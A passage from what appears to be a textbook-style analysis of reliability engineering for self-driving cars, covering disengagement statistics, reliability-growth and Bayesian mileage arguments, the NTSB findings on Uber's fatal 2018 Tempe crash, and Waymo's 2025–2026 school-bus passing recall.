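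Its fitted curves showed falling disengagement rates for every company but Zoox. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) later analysed the same records by month in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*. They allowed for disengagements varying more from month to month than a simple random process would produce, which makes an apparent trend less certain. They could then no longer distinguish Waymo's improvement from no change.

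| Company | Cars | Miles | Disengagements | Per 1,000 miles | Monthly change in rate, from Pan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 123 | 2.71 million | 224 | 0.083 | −2.1%, compatible with no change |
| Cruise | 304 | 1.28 million | 154 | 0.120 | −7.0% |
| Pony AI | 23 | 191,000 | 43 | 0.225 | −13.6% |
| Zoox | 32 | 98,000 | 58 | 0.593 | +0.8%, compatible with no change |

Even Pony AI's steep decline should be read with some caution. Hong and colleagues found that all of its disengagements in about the first 200 days came from two cars that had driven very little. Zoox's flat trend is also uncertain because its fleet drove few miles.

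A total can also hide differences between kinds of failure. Jäger, Krolo and Jäger (2025), in *Approach for a reliability proof of autonomous vehicles compared to human drivers*, separated Waymo's disengagements by reported cause, using cars that entered service between April 2019 and November 2022. In one group of these cars, disengagements due to software discrepancies became more frequent at first, then fell markedly after about six months. Perception discrepancies, in which the system fails to detect objects accurately, did not improve. Their rate per day was almost constant after about 100 days, and their rate per mile rose at high mileages, especially beyond 18,000 miles.

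Perception depends heavily on learned components, so this is roughly the pattern to expect if retraining is less effective than repairing code. But the records did not include software versions, and harder routes or a few unusual cars at high mileage could have produced the same pattern.

### Disengagements and harm

A disengagement is only loosely a failure, because a person helps decide when it happens. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) points out that a nervous driver may take over when the car would have coped, or because the ride is uncomfortable, which adds a disengagement to the record where there was no danger. An inattentive driver may miss a dangerous moment that passes without consequences, so it goes unrecorded.

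These errors may change as the car improves. Drivers who come to trust the automation may watch the road less closely and take over less readily, so the disengagement rate could fall partly because supervision has got worse. Companies can also influence the rate. Merkel warns that if regulators made it a condition of approval, companies might be tempted to tell their drivers not to intervene in marginal cases.

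Accidents did not show the same trend. Merkel cites a study by Favarò and colleagues of Waymo's accidents up to 2017, in which the number of accidents grew in proportion to distance while disengagements became much rarer. The cars may still have become safer, since other drivers cause many of the collisions and the safety drivers presumably prevented some that the car would have caused. But a fall in disengagements does not necessarily mean a corresponding fall in injuries.

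### How many miles without a death

Another approach is to count the harm directly. Suppose the probability of a death is the same for every mile and each mile is independent of the others. The calculation is then the same as for the Therac-25's treatments. To claim with 95% confidence that the probability is no higher than $p$, the cars must drive $\ln 0.05/\ln(1-p)$ miles without a death, or about $3/p$. This approximation is often called the rule of three.

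In 2016, Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated how far self-driving cars would have to drive to show, with 95% confidence, that their death rate was no higher than that of American human drivers, which was about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. As Zhao and colleagues recount, the cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about twelve and a half years to cover that distance. If one death occurred, the requirement would rise to about 435 million miles.

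The 95% means that a fleet with a rate above $p$ would have had less than a 5% chance of driving that far without a death. It is not the probability that the fleet is safe enough, which would also depend on what people had reason to believe about the fleet's safety before the test.

This problem is much older than self-driving cars. Two 1993 papers, one by Littlewood and Strigini and one by Butler and Finelli, drew attention to it for critical software in general. Littlewood and Strigini concluded that failure-free testing alone would take infeasibly long to show that a system has "ultra-high reliability".

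Merkel suggested that growth models might offer a way around the problem for cars, because they use the record of earlier versions instead of starting again with each new version. They can also use disengagements, which are far more common than deaths. Zhao and colleagues objected in their 2019 study that safety depends on the forecast made just after the latest change. That change may have made the car much worse, and the model will not reflect this until the next failure. Their objection seems decisive on this point, because a passenger in the updated car needs that forecast to be right. A manager deciding how many test cars to hire can tolerate an occasional bad forecast.

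### Evidence from before the road test

Engineers usually know something about a car before it goes on the road, and Bayesian inference lets them use that knowledge. It starts with a prior, a set of probabilities for the possible failure rates, and revises these as test results arrive. But deaths are so rare that engineers may learn very little from the road test, so the conclusion depends largely on the prior. An analyst who picks a convenient curve for the prior may build in optimism without noticing.

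Zhao and colleagues use conservative Bayesian inference. The analyst only has to state a limited belief, such as 90% confidence that the car meets its design target. Many complete priors are compatible with that belief, and the method uses the one that gives the least favourable answer.

Let $\varepsilon$ be the target rate, $p$ the higher rate that the test should rule out, and $\theta$ the initial confidence that the car meets its target. If no deaths have occurred, the worst case puts probability $\theta$ on a car that only just meets the target and the rest on a car that only just fails to meet $p$. After $n$ miles without a death, the confidence that the rate is no higher than $p$ is at least

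$$\frac{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n}{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n + (1-\theta)(1-p)^n}.$$

In the main example, $p$ is the human death rate and the target is a hundred times lower. Reaching 95% confidence takes 69 million miles instead of 275 million if the initial confidence is 90%, but 476 million if it is 10%.

The saving therefore comes entirely from a bold initial belief. Before any road test, the engineers are already 90% sure that the car is a hundred times safer than a human driver. Zhao and colleagues suggest that such confidence could rest on a simple safety subsystem with no learned components, such as one that stops the car. Engineers could check this subsystem by conventional methods. An independent interlock similarly made the Therac-25 safer without anyone having to trust the rest of its code. But the subsystem would also have to detect when the car should stop, which may require a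 learned component. The researchers acknowledge that justifying strong enough beliefs remains an open problem.

The method also requires a great deal of driving once deaths occur. In another of their examples, 43 people have died and the company wants to show that its cars are 20% safer than human drivers. The classical calculation requires about 5 billion miles, and the conservative one about 79 billion.

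### When the repair is retraining

Pan and colleagues propose treating retraining as the repair in a growth model and comparing failure rates before and after it. Recording this comparison is sensible, but retraining does not have the effect that the classic models assume. When AECL moved an instruction in the Therac-25's program, an engineer could work out which behaviour would change. Retraining adjusts weights that the learned component uses for many tasks, so a car that gets better at recognising cyclists at night could get worse at something that nobody retested.

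A failure that appears in a new version where the old version behaved correctly is called a regression. Hand-written programs have regressions too, so the assumption of perfect repair was never quite true. A small change to the Jelinski-Moranda model shows how much it matters. Suppose each repair removes one fault and adds $r$ new ones on average, with the same failure rate as the others. The expected number left after $k$ repairs is

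$$N - (1-r)k.$$

If each repair removes one fault but introduces $r$ new ones on average, a program that starts with 50 faults and has an $r$ of 0.5 will have about 28 left after 43 repairs, compared with seven if every repair is perfect. If $r$ is 1, repairs don't reduce the number of faults on average. A developer could estimate $r$ by running every new version on a library of old situations, but the estimate would miss regressions that the library doesn't cover.

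The assumption that use stays the same is also doubtful. Merkel expects companies to start testing in fairly easy conditions and then move on to heavier traffic, bad weather and poorer roads. This changes the operational profile, so the disengagement rate can rise even if the car has improved in every situation where it had already been tested. A company could also lower the rate by driving on easier streets. Towards the end of the period Merkel studied, Waymo was moving much of its testing to Arizona, and it was also using simulation and a private test track. The California mileage therefore measured only part of the effort that went into improving its cars.

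It is also unclear what a fixed stock of faults would mean for a learned component. A programmer can remove wrong instructions one at a time, but nobody can divide the weights of a neural network into a countable set of defects. The Musa-Okumoto model does not assume a finite number of faults, but its failure intensity still falls towards zero with enough testing.

Hong, Lian and colleagues (2021), in *Statistical Perspectives on Reliability of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, doubt even that. They argue that an AI system may contain intrinsic errors that no amount of testing will remove, and that its performance depends more on its surroundings than that of ordinary software. Its reliability, the probability of running for a given time without failure, may therefore never approach 1. They point to a proposal by Bastani and Chen from 1990, which adds a second source of failures with a constant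 rate $c$. Combined with the Goel-Okumoto formula, this gives

$$\lambda(t) = ab\,e^{-bt} + c.$$

If $c$ is 0.01 per hour, the program in the earlier example will never do better than one failure per 100 hours. Its chance of getting through ten hours without a failure levels off at about 90%, however long the testing lasts.

Waymo's perception record and Zoox's flat trend are compatible with such a floor, but neither proves it exists. A rate can stay level because the test routes get harder as fast as the cars improve. Even a real floor may be specific to one design and its sensors, in which case a better camera or a different kind of network could lower it. The argument is a good reason not to assume that reliability will keep growing towards perfection, but developers cannot use it to predict where growth will stop.

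Each new version also makes it unclear how much the old mileage still counts as evidence of safety. Zhao and colleagues extended conservative Bayesian inference to this case. Suppose version A has driven 69 million miles without a death, enough to support the claim that it is at least as safe as a human driver. If the company is certain that version B is no more dangerous than A, B needs no further testing. If the company is 99% sure, B has to drive about 19 million miles without a death, and if it is 80% sure, about 170 million. The same figures apply when an unchanged car moves to a new city.

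The last figure is more than version A itself needed because the company began with a strong belief about A's safety, whereas it has assumed only that B is probably no worse than A. If it has equally good independent evidence about B, it can assess B from scratch. Either way, resolving a modest doubt about an update takes a lot of driving. The 100-car fleet above would need more than ten months to drive 19 million miles, and developers release updates far more often than that.

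### Crash rates of driverless cars

Once cars carry passengers without a safety driver, analysts can compare their crashes with those of human drivers. Crashes are much more common than deaths, so comparing crash rates takes far fewer miles than comparing death rates. Jäger and colleagues (2025) made this comparison for Waymo's driverless cars in San Francisco up to February 2024. Their human benchmark was ride-hail drivers who drove about 5.6 million miles in the same city between 2016 and 2018, excluding certain faster roads. These drivers had a crash every 15,414 miles, and one with a meaningful risk of injury every 85,027 miles.

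Usually only one driver is mainly to blame for a collision between two cars, so the researchers doubled both distances to estimate how far a human driver goes for each crash that driver causes. By the rule of three, a driverless fleet that caused no crashes would need to drive about 92,000 miles to match the human record for all crashes, and about 510,000 miles for crashes with a risk of injury.

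Waymo's cars had driven about 1.24 million miles and been in 21 crashes. In most of these, another vehicle hit a Waymo car that had stopped in traffic. The researchers blamed the Waymo car for five crashes and thought that at most two of those five carried a meaningful risk of injury. They concluded that the cars were at least as reliable as the human drivers.

The evidence is fairly strong for crashes of all kinds. Five crashes in 1.24 million miles imply, with 95% confidence, that Waymo's cars drive at least 118,000 miles per crash they cause, compared with about 31,000 for the humans. The margin is small for crashes that could injure someone. If Waymo's cars caused two of those, the corresponding minimum is about 197,000 miles per crash, compared with about 170,000 for the humans. But the 170,000 figure is an estimate based on 66 crashes, so it could easily be off by a quarter in either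 direction.

The researchers also had to assign blame from short reports that often lacked basic information such as speed. For the human drivers, they instead assumed fault in half the crashes. The calculation treats Waymo's crash rate as constant over two years, although the fleet grew considerably in that time and its software presumably changed.

A fleet comparison of this kind can show how a company's cars performed on average, on the roads they used and with the software they had at the time. It cannot establish how they compare on deaths, because 1.24 million miles is less than half of one per cent of the 275 million that Kalra and Paddock's calculation requires, and the ride-hail study did not include a count of fatal crashes. Cars that perform well on average can also fail repeatedly in one particular situation, as Waymo's later did with stopped school buses.

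## The fatal Uber test-car crash in Tempe, 2018

On the night of 18 March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona. It was the first recorded death of a pedestrian in a collision with a self-driving car. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents, obtained the car's record of how its software had labelled her and what path it had predicted for her. This record can help explain why the car hit her, which a crash rate cannot do. The NTSB's final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), uses it to give a detailed timeline of the last six seconds before the crash. Nobody could produce such a timeline for the Therac-25 accidents.

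### The last six seconds

The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber's Advanced Technologies Group (ATG) had fitted with cameras, radars and a lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. It was driving itself along a mapped test route at about 44 mph. One employee, Rafaela Vasquez, sat in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency. Herzberg was crossing from the car's left, away from any crosswalk.

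The software gave each object one of four labels: vehicle, pedestrian, bicyclist or other. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, a technical report from the investigation's public file, a label usually came with a goal, such as following the lane for a vehicle. The software predicted an object's path by combining this goal with the object's earlier positions, called its tracking history. Whenever the label changed, the software stopped using the history and treated the object as new. Objects labelled "other" had no goal, so the software predicted that they would stay where they were.

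| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path | Events |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | Radar detects Herzberg and estimates her speed |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary | Lidar detects her as a new object |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary | No tracking history after the change of label |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left | Label stays the same, so history is available |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and other, alternating | Stationary or along the left lane | History lost at every change |
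| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | History lost again |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane | Label stays the same |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | Software plans to steer round her on the right |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path | Software predicts a collision; one-second delay begins |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path | Delay ends; alert sounds; software plans a gentle slowdown |
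| 0.02 | | | Vasquez turns the steering wheel |

The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph, and Vasquez braked 0.7 seconds later. The car had slowed slightly before the impact, but only because it was approaching a planned right turn.

The sensors detected Herzberg from about 350 feet away. For the next four seconds, the software predicted she would either stand still or travel along the neighbouring lane. Its plan 1.5 seconds before impact would have steered the car to the right, the direction she was walking.

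### Why the car did not brake hard

ATG's engineers defined an emergency as a situation in which avoiding a collision would require braking harder than 7 m/s², about 70% of the acceleration due to gravity, or a jerk (rate of change in braking) above 5 m/s³. In an emergency, the software held back its braking for one second. ATG called this delay action suppression and told investigators that it had added the delay because it was worried about false alarms that would make the car brake or swerve violently. During that second, the software checked the hazard and looked for another path, and the operator could take over. The software did not alert her when the delay began.

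If the car could still avoid the collision within its limits after the delay, it braked as hard as those limits allowed. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and slowed down gently. The engineers had not designed it to brake hard just to make an impact less severe.

The delay could by itself make a collision unavoidable. At 43 mph, a car travels 63 feet in one second and needs about 87 feet to stop when braking at 7 m/s². In Tempe, only about 70 feet remained when the software predicted the collision, so it was already too late to stop.

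Braking could still have reduced the force of the impact. A rough calculation from the recorded speeds, ignoring any lag in the brakes, suggests that immediate braking at 7 m/s² would have cut the impact speed to roughly 20 mph. But under the jerk limit, the brakes would have needed up to 1.4 seconds to reach that deceleration, which was longer than the time left. Removing the delay but keeping the jerk limit would therefore have helped only a little, as the car would still have hit Herzberg at more than 30 mph.

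The Volvo also had its own emergency braking system, which ATG had set to switch off whenever the car drove itself. Its radar used the same frequencies as ATG's, and the brakes could not prioritize conflicting commands from the two systems. After the crash, Volvo simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's walk with its system switched on. The car avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, but in a track test by Thatcham Research in Britain, a standard XC90 also either avoided a dummy pushing a bicycle or slowed down considerably before hitting it.

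### The operator and the company

Vasquez was streaming a television show on her phone. She was looking down towards the phone for 34% of the time that the car was moving on public roads. Her last look down lasted about five seconds and ended about one second before the impact. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to see Herzberg and respond in time.

The NTSB describes this distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency, in which people monitor an automated system poorly, especially if it rarely fails. Vasquez had completed the same route 73 times with the car driving itself, and ATG's fleet had completed the route about 50,000 times. Because of complacency, a more accurate classifier could make operators worse at catching its remaining errors.

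Until autumn 2017, ATG put two people in each test car. It then switched to one, which allowed it to run more cars. Cameras recorded the operators, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings. Between April 2017 and February 2018, ATG caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule and dismissed nine of them. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had checked Vasquez's recordings before the crash. According to the NTSB's *Operations Factors Group Chairman's Factual Report*, ATG had a team for technical safety but no separate operational safety division, safety manager or formal safety plan. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024) adds that Vasquez thought an automatic braking system was on, although Uber had disabled it.

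ATG trained its operators to watch for people crossing roads away from crosswalks, and operators told investigators that they routinely encountered such people. But the engineers had not included crossing away from a crosswalk among the goals the software could assign to a pedestrian. The software could sometimes predict such a crossing from a person's movement, but only if it kept labelling that person as a pedestrian.

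The board determined that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the driving environment and the automated system because she was distracted by her phone throughout the trip. It listed ATG's inadequate procedures for assessing safety risks, ineffective oversight of operators, and lack of adequate measures against automation complacency as contributing factors, and attributed all three to the company's "inadequate safety culture". The other factors it named were Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and insufficient oversight of testing by Arizona's transport department. The board did not include the classifier or the braking rules in its probable-cause statement, but covered them in its findings as risks that ATG had failed to manage or had increased.

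### A fault tree after the fact

The NTSB's evidence is detailed enough to draw a fault tree of the crash. Let the top event $T$ be that the car hits a crossing pedestrian at nearly full speed. The basic events are:

- $X$: a pedestrian crosses in front of the car away from a crosswalk.
- $C$: the classifier keeps changing its label and never settles on "pedestrian".
- $H$: the software drops the tracking history at each change.
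- $B$: the emergency rules hold back hard braking.
- $V$: the Volvo's own emergency braking is off.
- $O$: the operator does not react in time.

A single AND gate joins them:

$$T = X \land C \land H \land B \land V \land O.$$

The tree has one minimal cut set with six members, so the absence of any one of them would probably have prevented the crash or made it less severe. Three of them, $H$, $B$ and $V$, were part of the design and were present whenever the car drove itself, so only the other three were left to chance. An analyst who gave all six small probabilities and multiplied them would underestimate the risk. Pedestrians routinely crossed mid-block, and the NTSB considers classification errors normal in a system under development. When both happened at once, the only remaining safeguard was Vasquez, who spent a third of the drive looking down.

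ATG's safety practice does not appear as a basic event because it affected several basic events. The company relied on the operator to make up for the braking delay and the loss of the Volvo's system, then removed the second operator and rarely checked on the remaining one. A proper risk assessment might have caught the problems with all of these decisions.

The tree explains $C$ much less well. An engineer can read the rule behind $H$ and predict what it will do when the label next changes, much as investigators could trace the Yakima overdose to a one-byte counter. The NTSB did not trace the changing labels to a cause and observed only that identifying objects is difficult for any automated driving system.

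The missing provision for mid-block crossings is also hard to place. In one passage, the NTSB says it is why the software never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian, but elsewhere it treats classification and path prediction as separate limitations. If they were separate, a new goal for pedestrians would not have helped by itself, because the software never classified her as one. The formula above therefore leaves out the missing provision.

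### What better training data would have changed

The NTSB does not describe how ATG built the classifier or what data it used, but it writes that the development of such systems relies on machine learning and "is expected to contain errors and failures". The classifier was presumably a learned component. If so, the factors divide as follows.

| Factor | Kind | Would better training data have removed it? |
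|---|---|---|
| Changing and incorrect labels | Error of the learned classifier | Possibly |
| Loss of history when the label changed | Rule written by engineers | No |
| No goal of crossing mid-block | Missing requirement | No |
| Delay and limits on emergency braking | Rules written by engineers | No, but fewer false alarms would have weakened the case for the delay |
| Volvo's emergency braking switched off | Design decision | No |
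| Operator watching her phone | Human error | No |
| One operator per car, few checks | Company's safety practice | No |

With more training examples of people pushing bicycles at night, the classifier might have consistently labeled Herzberg a pedestrian. The software could then have used her movement to predict that she would cross. But the same rules would have applied to the next object that the classifier could not label consistently, such as a person pushing a wheelbarrow. Calling the crash a training shortfall or a distribution failure would therefore be a guess about one factor that leaves out the others.

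The car could have avoided Herzberg even though the classifier mislabeled her. It needed to predict that something was about to enter its lane, which did not require knowing whether the object was a person or a bicycle. Her positions over several seconds showed her moving sideways across the road. But a hand-written rule made the software ignore an object's earlier positions whenever its label changed, so the classification error also kept the car from predicting where she was going.

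ATG later replayed the sensor data from the crash through its software of September 2018. The new version classified Herzberg correctly 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact and predicted that she would cross. It would have begun braking more than four seconds before that time and avoided her. This is good evidence that the sensors had gathered enough information. But the new version differed from the old in several ways, so the replay cannot show whether keeping the history would have been enough with the old classifier.

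### Changes, recommendations and the criminal case

ATG stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash and resumed in December 2018 on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, at no more than 25 mph. By then it had made these changes:

- The software kept an object's history when its label changed, and it could assign pedestrians the goal of crossing mid-block.
- The car braked without the one-second delay, even if braking could only soften the impact. ATG also raised the jerk limit to 20 m/s³. In the rough calculation above, the higher limit and immediate braking would have reduced the impact speed to about 25 mph.
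- The Volvo's emergency braking stayed on. ATG moved its own radars to another frequency and worked with Volvo on which system should take priority.
- Two people rode in each car, and a camera system sounded a chime if the one in the driver's seat looked away for several seconds.

ATG reported no increase in false alarms after it removed the delay. That is encouraging, but the tests were on a short loop at 25 mph, which is much easier than Mill Avenue at 45 mph.

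The NTSB asked the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety, to require companies to submit safety self-assessments before testing on public roads, and to evaluate those assessments. Companies had been submitting them voluntarily, and NHTSA published no evaluations. The NTSB asked Arizona to require an application with a plan for managing crashes and inattentive operators, and to have experts review the application before granting a permit. It also asked the American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators to encourage other states to do the same. It recommended that ATG finish setting up a formal safety management system, which the company expected to take four or five years. Another developer later acquired ATG, and the NTSB closed that recommendation in April 2024, according to the NTSB's *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations*.

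The NTSB does not assign legal blame, but its chair described the crash as "the last link of a long chain of actions and decisions" by an organisation that did not put safety first. In 2019, prosecutors said Uber was not criminally liable, and the company settled a civil case with Herzberg's family out of court (Ryan, 2024, *What's my role?*). Vasquez was the only person to face criminal charges. Prosecutors charged her with negligent homicide in September 2020. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in July 2023, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation (NHPR, 2023, *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment*). *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels* describes her offence as an undesignated felony, which a court could reclassify as a misdemeanour if she completed her probation.

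## Waymo robotaxis and stopped school buses, 2025 to 2026

In autumn 2025, Waymo's driverless taxis repeatedly drove past school buses that had stopped to let children on or off. The taxis had no operator on board to intervene, as Vasquez should have done in Tempe. Waymo traced at least a dozen of the failures to one software release, in which a change to one part of the system caused an older part to make wrong decisions. The company had updated its whole fleet by mid-November, but some of its cars still passed stopped buses afterward.

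American school buses have flashing red lights and a stop arm, a sign that swings out from the left side of the bus. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that every state requires traffic in both directions to stop for these signals on a two-lane road without a median. Human drivers break these laws an estimated 42 million times a year. Waymo and the school districts reported no collisions in the bus incidents, but the cars' failures still created a hazard because a child who crosses in front of a stopped bus relies on the traffic standing still.

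### A new prediction method and an old feature

The main account of the defect is Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which the company filed with NHTSA. Waymo had designed its cars to keep out of the way of "priority vehicles", including public buses and school buses. The release of 20 August 2025 changed how the system predicts what other road users intend to do. The failure then developed roughly like this:

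1. A school bus stops with its lights flashing and its stop arm out, and the Waymo car slows down or stops.
2. The prediction software estimates what the bus and other nearby vehicles are about to do.
3. From these estimates, the system infers that its own car is blocking the bus or another priority vehicle.
4. The feature for priority vehicles calls for the car to get out of the way.
5. The system gives this more weight than staying put, and the car drives past while the stop arm is still out.

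The feature in step 4 existed before the release, but the behaviour appeared only after it. The old predictions must therefore have rarely or never led to the inference in step 3 during such encounters. The ranking in step 5 was presumably a dormant fault, like the stuck switch in the lift, until the new predictions began to trigger it.

Testing either part alone could easily miss this failure. Engineers often judge a predictor by comparing its forecasts with what road users then did. A stopped school bus eventually pulls away, so a forecast that it is about to move may be only half a minute early, and the new method could still be more accurate on average. A test of the priority feature might put the car in front of a bus that really was trying to get past, and the car would correctly move. Only a test that combined the new predictions, the old ranking and an extended stop arm would expose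 the problem.

Waymo could have caught this regression by running the complete software on a library of encounters with stopped school buses. Ordinary road testing was less likely to catch it, because any cars tested in July or early August, when most schools were closed, would have encountered few school buses.

Waymo did not say in the recall report whether the new prediction method was learned. It may well have been, since developers commonly use neural networks to predict how road users will move. But a hand-written predictor that made the same forecasts would have caused the same failure.

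The usual explanations for failures of trained systems do not fit this one very well. The buses behaved as they had before August, but the company's own update had changed the predictions that the priority feature relied on. The feature therefore received a new kind of input, even though the car did not. One could call this a distribution failure inside the system. More training data on school buses might have prevented the mistaken inference, but a rule that the car must stay put while the stop arm is out would have prevented it too.

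### The hotfix and the Austin violations

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 August 2025 | First release with the new prediction method; most of the fleet receives it in mid-September |
| 22 September | First event that Waymo later attributes to the defect |
| 17 October | NHTSA opens an investigation |
| 5 to 17 November | Waymo updates all affected cars |
| 20 November | Austin's school district demands that Waymo stop driving at school-bus hours |
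| Early December | Waymo collects data on the district's buses |
| 10 December | Waymo files the recall |
| 12 January 2026 | A car passes a bus after a remote assistant's wrong answer |
| 6 November 2026 | NHTSA opens a query into whether the recall worked |

On 22 September, a Waymo car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and drove on before the stop arm had retracted. Waymo found the incident through its own monitoring, and the police issued no citation. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) describes an incident in Atlanta on the same day, in which a Waymo car came out of a side street, stopped, and drove around the front of a bus and down its left side, close to students getting off. It is unclear whether the two accounts refer to the same event. NHTSA learned of the Atlanta incident from a media report and opened its investigation in response. Waymo's cars were driving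 about two million miles a week, and the agency thought similar incidents had very likely already happened.

In October, Waymo's engineers investigated why its cars were passing school buses more often, and found the defect. On 30 October a company safety committee decided to release the repair as a hotfix, an update outside the normal schedule. The hotfix changed the ranking in step 5 so that keeping out of other vehicles' way no longer takes priority over remaining stopped for a bus with its lights flashing or its stop arm out. This was a sensible place for the repair because the new ranking should keep the car stopped even if the predictor still makes the mistake in step 3, provided the car recognises the bus's signals.

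The recall covered 3,067 vehicles. Waymo owned them all and had updated them by the time it filed, so no car had to go to a workshop. The company linked 12 citations to the defect, all dated between 25 September and 14 November.

The Austin school district alone had counted more violations than that. It wrote to Waymo on 20 November that the company's cars had illegally passed its school buses 19 times since the start of the school year, or about 1.5 times a week (Austin ISD, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066*, 2025). In one case, the Waymo car drove on while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road. Five of the violations came after Waymo assured the district on 5 November that software updates were in place.

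The last five of the 19 violations are weak evidence that the hotfix failed, because some or all of those cars may have been running the old software. FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles* dates the 19 violations from 19 August to 14 November, so the last five all happened while Waymo was still updating its fleet.

This cannot explain the later violations. On 1 December a car passed a bus that was loading students and had been showing red lights for nearly a minute, according to a district official quoted in Fox Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars illegally moving past school buses in Texas*. Four more violations between 11 December and 12 January brought Austin's total to 24.

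In early December the district lent Waymo a parking lot and seven buses from different manufacturers. Waymo brought two cars and worked there for four hours, according to the district's transport director, Kris Hafezizadeh, in School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. Waymo later said it had used the session to collect data on "various light patterns and conditions", in a statement printed in FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*.

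That description suggests that engineers were by then also concerned with how well the cars recognised a bus's signals, a different problem from the ranking in the recall report. Recordings of many light patterns would help train or test a learned component that recognises them. But a few hours with seven buses in a parking lot cannot cover many road conditions, such as low sun or a stop arm half hidden by traffic. Hafezizadeh said that two or three more violations followed the session.

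### The remote assistant's answer

Waymo's cars can send questions to remote assistants, who advise a car but do not drive it. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives preliminary findings on an incident in Austin in which an assistant made a mistake.

At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street with its red lights flashing and two stop arms extended. It was daylight and the weather was clear. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. It sent remote assistance the prompt "is this a school bus with active signals?" Meanwhile, four other vehicles drove past the bus. An assistant in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the Waymo car drove on while the stop arms were still out, as did the car behind it.

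The same failure happened here in a different way. The car had stopped correctly, and nothing in the NTSB's account suggests that it started moving again to avoid blocking another vehicle. In a fault tree, an AND gate would join the software's uncertainty about the signals with the assistant's wrong answer. The November hotfix addressed neither. The assistant was meant to be a safeguard for cases the software could not resolve, but the system also let a wrong answer override a correct decision to stop.

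The NTSB has not published what the remote assistant could see, how long the decision took, or whether the passing traffic influenced it. If other drivers' behaviour made the signals seem inactive, it could be a common cause of errors by both the software and the assistant.

On 3 December 2025, before the January incident, NHTSA asked for the criteria by which the software or a remote assistant decides that a car may proceed past a stopped bus (NHTSA, *Information Request ID PE25013-1*, 2025). The NTSB is investigating the January incident together with similar ones in Austin. Phil Koopman, an engineer who has worked on self-driving car safety for about 30 years, expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months, which would mean 2027 at the earliest (Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*).

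### One fault among several, or an incomplete fix

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether a recall fixed the problem, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo finished its update in November 2025. NHTSA will also examine what caused these later incidents. Opening the query does not mean that the agency has found the remedy inadequate.

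In reliability-growth terms, the hotfix removed one of several faults, and the remaining faults caused the later failures. The January incident supports this explanation, as do several other facts. Waymo's engineers had noticed an increased rate of such events, which suggests that cars sometimes passed buses before the August release. Waymo attributed 12 citations to the defect, but Austin alone had recorded 19 violations, so at least seven of those were not on the company's list. Hafezizadeh also said that some cars passed a bus without stopping at all, whereas the recall report describes cars that had stopped or were stopping.

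Cases in Atlanta may support the same conclusion. *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (Atlanta Journal-Constitution, 2025) reported six there from May to 11 November. The August release cannot have caused any that happened before it.

But the hotfix may also have been incomplete. If a car stopped for a bus and then failed to recognise that the bus's lights were flashing, the new ranking would not hold the car back, because the software would have detected no active signals. The priority feature could then still move the car out of the way. An engineer could count this as the old fault, only partly repaired, or as a separate fault in recognising lights, so the number of faults depends on how they are described.

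The August release also fits these models poorly because it caused failures without necessarily adding a defect to the part that Waymo later repaired. The ranking had been harmless under the old predictions. Counting the faults in each component would not have shown how many could become active together after the next update.

In its information request, NHTSA asked for the exact software version, video, the paths the car had predicted for other road users, and an explanation of the system's decision for each incident. With these records, investigators could sort the failures by mechanism and check whether the mechanism described in the recall report ever occurred again.

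### Why the counts are not enough

It may seem obvious that a repair failed if most incidents came after it. But the new software has been in use for much longer than the defective release was, which was widespread only from mid-September to mid-November 2025. Let $f$ be the share of incidents that happened after the repair, and let $n_{\text{before}}$ and $n_{\text{after}}$ be the numbers of encounters with stopped school buses in the two periods. The rates of failure per encounter then compare as

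$$\frac{r_{\text{after}}}{r_{\text{before}}} = \frac{f}{1-f}\cdot\frac{n_{\text{before}}}{n_{\text{after}}}.$$

Suppose 60% of the incidents came after the repair. The failure rate would have risen by half if the cars met the same number of stopped buses before and after, but fallen by three quarters if they met six times as many after.

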